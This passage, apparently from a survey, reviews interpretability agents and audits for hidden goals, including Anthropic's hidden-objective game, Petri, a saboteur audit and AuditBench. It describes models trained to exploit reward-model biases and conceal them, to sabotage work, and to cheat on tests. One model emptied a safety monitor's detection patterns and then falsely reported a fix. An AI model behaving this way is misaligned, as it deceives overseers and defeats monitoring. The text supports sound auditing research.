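Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, took this step for networks that process images. Their system, MAIA, is an interpretability agent, meaning a language model that chooses and runs experiments on a network to explain its parts. MAIA used a version of GPT-4 that could read images. It wrote short programs to find the 15 photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new pictures from a description, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response.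 In one case it generated pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, to see whether the neuron responded to bow ties in general. In another it added antelope horns to a horse, creating an image unlikely to appear in any collection of photographs.

To check MAIA's answers, the team built 85 artificial neurons whose behavior they had specified. Some responded to one thing, such as stripes, and some to either of two things, such as trains or instruments. Others responded to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw two descriptions of the same neuron and chose the more accurate one. They preferred MAIA's description to an older one-shot method's 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. The experts had used the same tools as MAIA, but on only a quarter of the neurons.

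MAIA could also help when the training data contained a misleading cue. Rott Shaham and colleagues used an image classifier trained on four dog breeds, each shown against its own kind of background. They asked MAIA to pick out, from 50 neurons, those that responded to a breed whatever the background, and it chose 22. When the backgrounds changed, a simple classifier built on these neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 78.6% for a classifier built on neurons chosen from one-shot labels. MAIA had no photographs of the breeds against other backgrounds, but it could generate such images itself. However, someone had to suspect the background first, and in this case the researchers told MAIA about it in its instructions.

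MAIA tended to look for evidence that confirmed its first idea, and to draw conclusions from too few images. The team reduced the first problem by letting MAIA show its images to a copy of the language model that had not been given the hypothesis, but they still considered human supervision necessary. Later agents kept MAIA's basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gave its agent a newer language model and more freedom in writing code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses its agent to name visual concepts, and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

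*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the same loop to sparse autoencoder features. Its system, InterpAgent, starts from a one-shot label and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then revises the label wherever the predictions fail. For example, a one-shot label described one feature as being about technology and troubleshooting, while the revised labels correctly described it as responding to informal French.

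Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. Each original label competed against four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% is therefore no improvement, and GPT-4o mini's revisions, at 64%, appear to have been worse on average than the original labels. Only Claude 4 Sonnet exceeded 80%, with 83% on just 60 features. The French example is more convincing than these overall figures.

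### Networks that come with an answer key

Explaining a circuit is harder than labeling a feature because it requires identifying what each component contributes to the result. The explanation is also harder to check, since researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. The easiest way to get such a network is to build it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so each step of the program has a known place in the network.

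Compiled weights look quite different from trained weights, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains a new network to imitate the compiled one. The training procedure makes particular components play the same roles as their counterparts in the compiled network, and penalizes any contribution from the rest. The result is 86 small transformers with known circuits and fairly natural weights. ACDC and EAP-IG performed about equally well at finding those circuits. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on these networks will not work on a leading language model. Success on them doesn't show that a method will work on a language model, though, since each network does only one small task and a language model does a great many.

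Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned 84 of these networks into a test of explanation, which they call AgenticInterpBench. The circuits have 163 components in total, about two each on average. The team traced every component back to the line of the program that it carries out, wrote a description of its role and gave it one of five tags:

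- An indicator detects a property of one token, such as whether it is an "x".
- An aggregator turns many positions into one quantity, such as a count.
- A router moves content from one position to another.
- A mapper transforms each position separately, for example by doing arithmetic on it.
- A combiner merges two or more signals.

### Observe, hypothesize, validate

Khan's team also built an agent called HYVE. It receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. In one of the networks, the output at each position is the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has two components. An MLP layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer computes the fraction. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined the MLP layer as follows:

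1. *Observe.* It compared the layer's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were at most 0.07 away from one another.
2. *Hypothesize.* It proposed that the layer signals whether the current token is "x".
3. *Validate.* It replaced the layer's output on an "x" with its output on a "c", and then did the reverse. The model's answers shifted by 97% and 99% of the amount expected if the token itself had changed.

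When an experiment refutes a hypothesis, HYVE records the failure and proposes another, up to three for each component. It sees the five tags only after it has examined every component, so they can't limit the hypotheses it considers. It then chooses the tags, writes a short description of each component and works out what task the whole circuit performs.

HYVE did less well on the attention head. It correctly said that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends mostly to the x's. The head attends equally to every position so far. It has to, because a head takes a weighted average of what it reads, and if it read only the x's, the average would always be 1. One of HYVE's planned tests was to replace the head's output with its average value and check whether the model's answers got worse. That test could not have exposed the mistake, because the answers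 would get worse whether the head attended mostly to the x's or equally to every position.

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE on four language models. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged all the descriptions, and the team kept the lower of their two scores. The two rows marked "0 to 2" show human ratings of 17 components. All other figures range from 0 to 1.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
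|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Planned experiment tests the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

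The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Every attention head in the benchmark is either an aggregator or a router, and 32 of the 43 are aggregators, while 72 of the 120 MLP layers are mappers. Labelling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper, without running any experiments, would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 0.64. Qwen's 0.67 is barely higher. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best score on them is 0.59.

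A correct description of the task doesn't prove much about the mechanism either, because an agent may be able to guess the task from the five examples. Khan's team compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the networks. Claude Code used the same language model and had the same information, but had no set steps to follow. It described the task correctly as often as HYVE, even though it intervened on only 15 of the networks and never loaded four of the others. HYVE did better on the individual components.

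### Where HYVE fails

Most of HYVE's failures came at the validation stage. With the three stronger models, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, but the planned experiment often tested only part of the hypothesis, or the code crashed before producing a result. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, commonly because of simple mistakes such as lists of the wrong shape or misuse of the software library. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always ran, but its experiments were less relevant to the hypotheses.

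Some of these failures should become rarer as models get better at programming, and Khan's team think that simpler tools would help too. A badly chosen experiment is more worrying because it runs without an error. In a network that detects spam keywords, HYVE proposed that an MLP layer combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to interfere with the layer at the positions of spam words and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the layer matters, but not that it combines information.

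The evidence about the hypotheses is limited. Only one member of the team rated whether they followed from the observations, and a hypothesis that follows from the observations can still be false. Two people rated the experiments and agreed only modestly. When the team skipped validation and went straight from the first hypothesis to the final description, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 0.83 to 0.69 for Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude, but by no more than 0.03 for the other two models, so the first hypothesis was often good enough on these small networks. Khan and colleagues still insist on validation, and they are right to, because readers have no reason to believe an untested guess even if it is true.

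### Adding three numbers in Llama

To see whether HYVE works on a network that learned its mechanism in ordinary training, Khan's team tried it on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Other researchers had already found a circuit the model uses for sums such as 12 + 30 + 45. The team chose ten components, worked out their roles by hand with a series of interventions, and asked three people to rate HYVE's descriptions.

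Three of the heads carry the first, second and third numbers to the last position, where the model produces the answer. Two others are backups for the third number. One of these backups, head 1 in layer 16, has almost no detectable effect when the model is intact. HYVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, first proposed that this head was the main carrier of the third number and predicted that accuracy would fall without it. Accuracy did not fall, so HYVE rejected the idea and proposed instead that the head takes over when the two stronger heads for the third number are missing. It removed the head along with those two and found a large further drop. In the team's own measurements, accuracy was 41% without the two stronger heads and 12% without all three.

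ACDC and plain gradients tend to miss backups like this one. HYVE avoided this problem by forming a hypothesis about several components at once. It was helped by its instructions, which included the list of ten components and its conclusions about those it had already examined. In a whole network, the number of possible combinations of components would be enormous.

The team also included four components that look important but aren't. When the team applied the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for the next token as if no later layers existed, the scores for these four favored the right answer. Yet removing any one of them hardly changed the model's accuracy. Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven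 wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's reversal suggests that success on small artificial networks is a poor guide to success on natural ones.

### Six published circuits

AgenticInterpBench leaves out *InterpBench*'s two networks for the indirect-object task, the one about Mary and John, because of a problem that Tal Haklay and colleagues had examined earlier in 2026 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They collected six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The smallest has eight heads and completes acronyms, and the largest has 64 and tracks which object is in which box. The six also include the Greater-Than circuit and two versions of the indirect-object circuit, in different models.

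Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 prompts for each circuit. It could look at where a head attends, apply the logit lens and patch activations, and could do all three on prompts it wrote itself. In each round it studied the latest results, wrote down several competing hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls across all the runs, about 14 per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one in the original paper.

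For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed batch of results from the same kinds of experiment and asked for an explanation in one pass. Both systems reproduced many of the human explanations, but neither did so reliably. Although the agent ran extra experiments, it had no consistent advantage over the one-shot version.

GPT-5's scores may understate the agent's work, because GPT-5 could only choose among the published descriptions and gave no extra credit for a more precise explanation. For example, the agent tested one of the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small on new sentences about companies and other non-human things, and concluded that the head works only for human names. Wang and colleagues had not described this limit. The agent also claimed that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense" because of how people interact, which none of its experiments had tested.

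### Inference or memory?

Another possibility is that Claude had already memorized the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit, without tools or internet access, it named the paper and described the circuit. It correctly listed, by layer and number, all 16 heads in five of the six classes the team used, though it also put two extra heads in one class. Yet during the experiments it never mentioned that it recognized the task, and it mostly avoided the paper's terminology. Its explanations also contained mistakes, so a reader could easily have thought it was working from scratch.

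A model can make a good guess about a circuit it does not remember. Claude said it did not know the study about objects in boxes, but when asked how such a circuit would have to work, it gave an outline broadly like the published one. It suggested that some heads link each object to its box, others identify the box being asked about, and later heads retrieve the object. Researchers have studied only a few simple behaviors this closely, and each has a limited number of sensible explanations, so a model can score well by recognizing the kind of explanation people usually give.

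To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay's team corrupted the results for the indirect-object circuit before the agent saw them. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent gets the real result, and at α = 1 it gets only shuffled numbers. Performance hardly changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the one-shot version.

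The fall shows that Claude was not simply reciting the paper, since noise would not have affected recitation. The flat stretch before the fall is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or found the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.7, the name keeps at least 24%, and the shuffled part adds a peak of 56% somewhere else. If that false peak falls on a different word in each prompt, only the right name stands out every time. An agent that compared ten prompts could then find the pattern without remembering the paper.

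The experiment would be more informative if the team replaced the real results with results from a different circuit. An agent relying on evidence would then give the other circuit's explanation, while one relying on memory would give the published one. Khan mostly avoids this problem by using small artificial circuits that few people have written about, and a Llama circuit published after the models' reported training cutoff.

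### When the answer key is wrong

Agreement with a published explanation is useful evidence only if the explanation is correct. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, human researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 as a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay's team then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This is probably far more than chance, so the label has some basis, but it leaves out most of what the head does.

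The circuit for objects in boxes has a larger problem. The original researchers put 40 heads in a group called the value fetchers, which are supposed to find the right object and copy it to the end. Haklay's team tested every head in the group on 500 examples. One head attended most strongly to the right object in 90% of the examples, but another did so in only 2%, and 28 of the 40 did so in fewer than half. For one head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in 66% of cases.

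The general account of the circuit may still be right, because a group of heads can do a job even if few of them do it reliably. But an agent would lose points for correctly describing a head that doesn't match its label. AgenticInterpBench avoids this problem because its answer key comes from the program that each network carries out.

### Comparing heads by swapping them

Haklay's team also wanted a test that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. One set of a head's weights determines where it attends, and another determines what it writes into the residual stream. The team swapped each set separately between every pair of heads in a circuit and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

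If *P* is the model's set of probabilities for the next token before the exchange, *Q* is the set afterwards and *M* is their average, the change is

*d* = √(½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*)),

where *D* is the KL divergence that ACDC uses. The distance between two heads is the average of the values of *d* for the two exchanges. A small distance means that the heads are nearly interchangeable.

These distances make it possible to score any way of sorting the heads into groups. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its own group, and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

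(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.5. A score near 1 means the head clearly belongs in its group, zero means another group would fit it equally well, and a negative score means another group would fit it better. The table gives average scores for groupings made by the human researchers, by the two automated systems and at random. It leaves out Greater-Than, in which all the heads belong to a single group.

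| Circuit | Human experts | Agent | One-shot | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colors of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

Both automated systems beat random grouping on all five circuits, so they found some real structure. The experts did better than both systems on four circuits and tied with the one-shot version on the fifth. The agent beat the one-shot version on two circuits and lost on three, which agrees with the earlier comparison. Results varied a lot between runs. The best grouping of the acronym heads by either system scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. A researcher could therefore run an agent several times and use the swap test to choose among the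 results.

Even the experts' scores are low, and the test may be partly responsible. Two heads in different layers could do the same job but need their inputs in different forms, so exchanging their weights would break both. Two heads that have little effect would also seem interchangeable, even if they did different jobs, because swapping them would change little. The test also scores only the groups, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly but described every group wrongly would get full marks. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

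### What agents add to localization

A circuit-finding algorithm can identify head 1 in layer 16 as important. HYVE could also find that the head carries the third number when two other heads fail to, and support this with an experiment that a person can repeat. HYVE is also cheap to run, costing about $148 for all 84 circuits with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or $1.76 per circuit, and $34 for all 84 with Gemini. Khan and colleagues see its immediate value in helping human researchers, who should be able to see both the failed and the successful experiments.

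Agents can also invent their own inputs. ACDC and EAP-IG work only with the pairs of prompts that a researcher has prepared, but an agent studying the cleaning robot could ask for a room with a cold radiator, if it thought of one.

In all these studies, people had already decided where the agent should look. Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA which neurons to examine. InterpAgent can search for features itself, but it needs groups of prompts that differ in some way the user cares about, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages. Khan's and Haklay's teams gave their agents ready-made circuits for behaviors that people had chosen, so neither study tested whether an agent can find a circuit or decide which behavior is worth studying. If a circuit lacks an important component, the agent may never examine that component. HYVE's instructions state that the listed components matter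 for the task and do not ask it to look for others.

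## Can automated investigators find a hidden goal?

HYVE and the other agents explained circuits for behaviors that people had already named. A claim about a goal is harder to check because it has to predict what a system will do in new situations. If the cleaning robot is seeking warmth, it should leave the dock when somebody moves the radiator, and also turn toward a patch of sunlight or a hot oven. An algorithm like ACDC searches for the circuit behind a single behavior, but these movements look quite different, so somebody first has to notice what they have in common.

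### A goal that researchers already suspected

Researchers have located part of a goal inside a network by hand. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers through a maze toward a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes heads for it and sometimes for the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but that its designers didn't intend. Mini's team chose this network because earlier researchers had documented goal misgeneralization in it.

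The team first tested whether the network's choice between cheese and corner was predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the network reaches a fork between the two, they tried to predict its choice from three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the team accounted for the number of steps along the path. The network is apparently more likely to go for cheese that is close on the screen, even if walls make the route long.

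Next, the team looked for activations that track the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The team moved the cheese, looked at pictures of the grids, and found eleven channels in which the active squares followed the cheese. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

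The team could also often send the network to a spot with no cheese by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, so that one channel marked that spot. This tests a goal hypothesis better than disabling the channel would, because the hypothesis must predict where the network will go, not just that it will perform worse. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking mechanisms that the team did not find. They also looked for only one of the two goals, and did not identify what sends the network to the corner.

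Mini and colleagues had both candidate goals in mind from the start. Their network's channels also resemble maps, so a person could recognize the cheese by looking at them. Someone investigating a language model usually has neither advantage.

### A game with a hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes a blind game that tested whether people could find a goal they hadn't been told about. One group trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and four other teams investigated the model.

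The goal involved how companies train chatbots. Human raters can't score every reply, so companies train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters' judgments. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

The researchers made up 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers used invented documents to teach a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it not to admit why it behaved this way.

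The remaining five biases were a test of whether the model had a goal or only 47 separate habits. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that the documents describe them as ones that reward models favor, so a model with only 47 habits would have no reason to show the other five. The trained model exploited biases it had never practiced on, which is good evidence that its goal was to do whatever it believed reward models favor.

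The four teams knew none of this. After a period of open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list or question the model about the subject. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

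The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes to find the hidden goal. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active sparse autoencoder features. One feature responded to text about biases in reward models, and the training passages that activated it most strongly revealed the goal.

The teams also used methods that didn't require access to the model's internals. They catalogued its odd replies and asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They sometimes wrote the beginning of the model's answer, phrasing it as the model's private notes on what not to mention. The model's continuation occasionally revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

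Anthropic's researchers were at first astonished by how well browsing features worked, but they then found that a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the revealing documents just as well. Their query was the fastest team's sentence. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the features may only have matched texts with similar meanings, as the search did.

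The features were more useful when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data with the text of such a recipe returns other recipes. But while the model was writing one, features for reward-model biases were active alongside the features for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and showed that they were part of the reason the model added chocolate.

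Unlike Mini and colleagues, the three successful teams had to find a goal they did not already know. However, the training data contained the answer in plain English. Anthropic warns that real training data may contain no such explanation, and that four teams are too few for strong conclusions.

### An agent plays the same game

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to an investigator agent, a language model that examines another model for hidden or unintended behavior. The agent could chat with the target, analyze its training data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, the output of an interpretability tool suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by asking it a few questions.

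Working alone, the agent won the game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Some improvement was to be expected, because even four independent attempts, each with a 13% success rate, would include at least one success 43% of the time. Picking out the right answer from the wrong ones is difficult, because the loop that combines the findings isn't given the goal either.

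Semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. The 42% may be inflated, though, because Anthropic's researchers developed the agent on the same model they tested it on. They took precautions but still list this as a limitation.

A transcript published by Anthropic shows how an agent can find the right answer and still end with a wrong one. At turn 30, the agent blamed a commercial bias that the target had picked up from reward-model training. By turn 132, it had searched the training data, found the invented research on reward models, and correctly identified this as the source. But it continued for almost 650 more turns and noticed odd behaviors in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. It reasoned that research on reward models would never cover such subjects, and concluded with 95% confidence that somebody had trained the target on coordinated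 false information about nearly everything.

There was a simpler explanation: a model that believes its graders like reminders to vote will add them to a conversation about sewing. The agent's final list had 139 behaviors, compared with the 52 biases the researchers had invented.

More importantly, the agent's final report traces the behaviors to false documents but does not identify the target's goal. This explains where the behaviors came from, but doesn't predict what the target would do if it learned of a 53rd bias. Anthropic still appears to have counted this run as a success, so the success rates may include answers that identify the source of a goal but not the goal itself.

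### Searching widely for bad behavior

The investigator was one of three agents that Anthropic introduced together. The second builds tests for a behavior that a researcher has described, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a target model in parallel, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but somebody had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

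Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that works much like the third agent. A person writes short "seed" instructions, each describing something to try. One language model turns each seed into a conversation with the target, and another scores the transcript for qualities such as deception. In its first test, Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 leading models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

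In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of audit on five models derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not trained them to evade an audit. The other two were harmless. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to examine the results.

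The researcher identified all five correctly. In one transcript, Petri had asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the problem was fixed. The researcher estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and a less than 50% chance for each harmless model. This clears the harmless models only weakly, and a real audit would have included following up on some warning signs.

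Without the researcher, the agent would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always pointed out the sabotage, but its overall report left out the evidence against the other two, whose average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. All five models showed a good deal of scattered misbehavior, which made the sabotage hard to pick out. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

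The researcher in this test already knew what kind of goal to look for. The task was to identify saboteurs, and one of Petri's existing scores measured unprompted sabotage of Anthropic. The test shows that an audit can confirm this kind of suspicion when the model makes little effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only makes subtle, honest-looking mistakes to be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would reveal the sabotage.

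A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 introduced an add-on that runs the test inside the software and instructions the model would have in real use. Anthropic also handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

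### Fifty-six models to investigate

Anthropic's investigator had been tested mainly on one planted goal, and the saboteur test had only three saboteur models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench* so that researchers could compare tools properly. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These include flattering the user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. The team planted each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained every model not to admit to its behavior.

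The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every target and every set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The team then added one tool at a time. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals. Three of the black-box tools make a target respond in an unusual way:

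- Text completion asks the target to continue a piece of raw text, outside any conversation.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message.
- Prefilling forces the target's answer to begin with words that the agent has chosen.

None of these helped when the agent had to operate them itself, but they helped a great deal in a "scaffolded" form. In this form, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results to the agent.

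| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In one case, scaffolded user sampling revealed a behavior the agent would have been unlikely to think of. The target gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered this, presumably because it had no reason to say it worked there. When the target wrote the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to be Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different companies, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version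 of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model. The hardest group of models had learned from example conversations and was the most resistant to admitting its behavior. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on this group, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents, the average was 51.3%.

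Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviors could pick ten at random, without examining the target, and include the correct one 71% of the time. The actual agent had to come up with its own guesses, but some behaviors on the list, such as flattery, are among the first that anyone would suggest. In a real audit, somebody would also have to find out which of the ten guesses was true.

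### Why useful evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

The agent never used plain text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helps because the second model does this work for the agent.

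Misleading output from a tool also drew the agent away from better ideas. Targets that had been steered toward honesty often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's transcripts had a similar effect. Its standard seeds are mostly about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviors. In runs where the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. One target withheld information when a user might harm an animal. The agent identified this in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but in only 37 with Petri. But Petri raised the agent's success from 17 runs to 41 with a target that agrees with users even when they are wrong.

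The third cause, which matters most for finding goals, is that the agent had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder tool found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another target becomes increasingly cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

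The two subtler saboteurs had escaped detection for a related reason. In both studies, the automated system collected the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion from it. Sheshadri's team suggest that more capable agents may do better, and the model they used, Claude Haiku 4.5, was small even at the time.

### When does it help to look inside?

Interpretability tools were essential to Anthropic's investigator but added little in AuditBench, probably in large part because the target models differed. The model in Anthropic's game had learned about the biases from documents that the investigators could search, so a feature that responded to those documents led to a written description of the answer. AuditBench's agent could not search the training data, and half of its targets had learned from examples that show the behavior without describing it.

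AuditBench's results fit this explanation. On the easiest group of models, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at around 34%. On the models most resistant to admitting their behavior, the tools slightly lowered the average success rate, whichever way the models had learned the behavior.

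The best black-box tool depended on written descriptions too. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on targets that had learned from documents, but was much less effective on the rest. Asking such a target to continue raw text is a good way to make it reproduce text from its training documents. Most of the large successes in these two studies therefore came from recovering a written description. They are much weaker evidence that an investigator could infer a goal that no document describes.

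The form of the evidence also differed. In Anthropic's game, a person could read the training passages behind a feature. AuditBench's agent received a filtered list of labels from an autoencoder that another company had trained on the original Llama model. That autoencoder may have had no separate feature for something the target learned later. Still, the labels sometimes helped. One target argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest version of this target, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With the best tools for this target, including two scaffolded black-box ones, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

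In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of looking inside a model from the effect of asking better questions. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

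When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track which facts affect the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflect which facts are in the prompt. This evidence suggests that white-box tools are most useful when a model's own explanations can't be trusted, but the gains so far are small. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes building interpretability tools that give agents exceptional gains as an open challenge.

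### Every answer was somebody's idea

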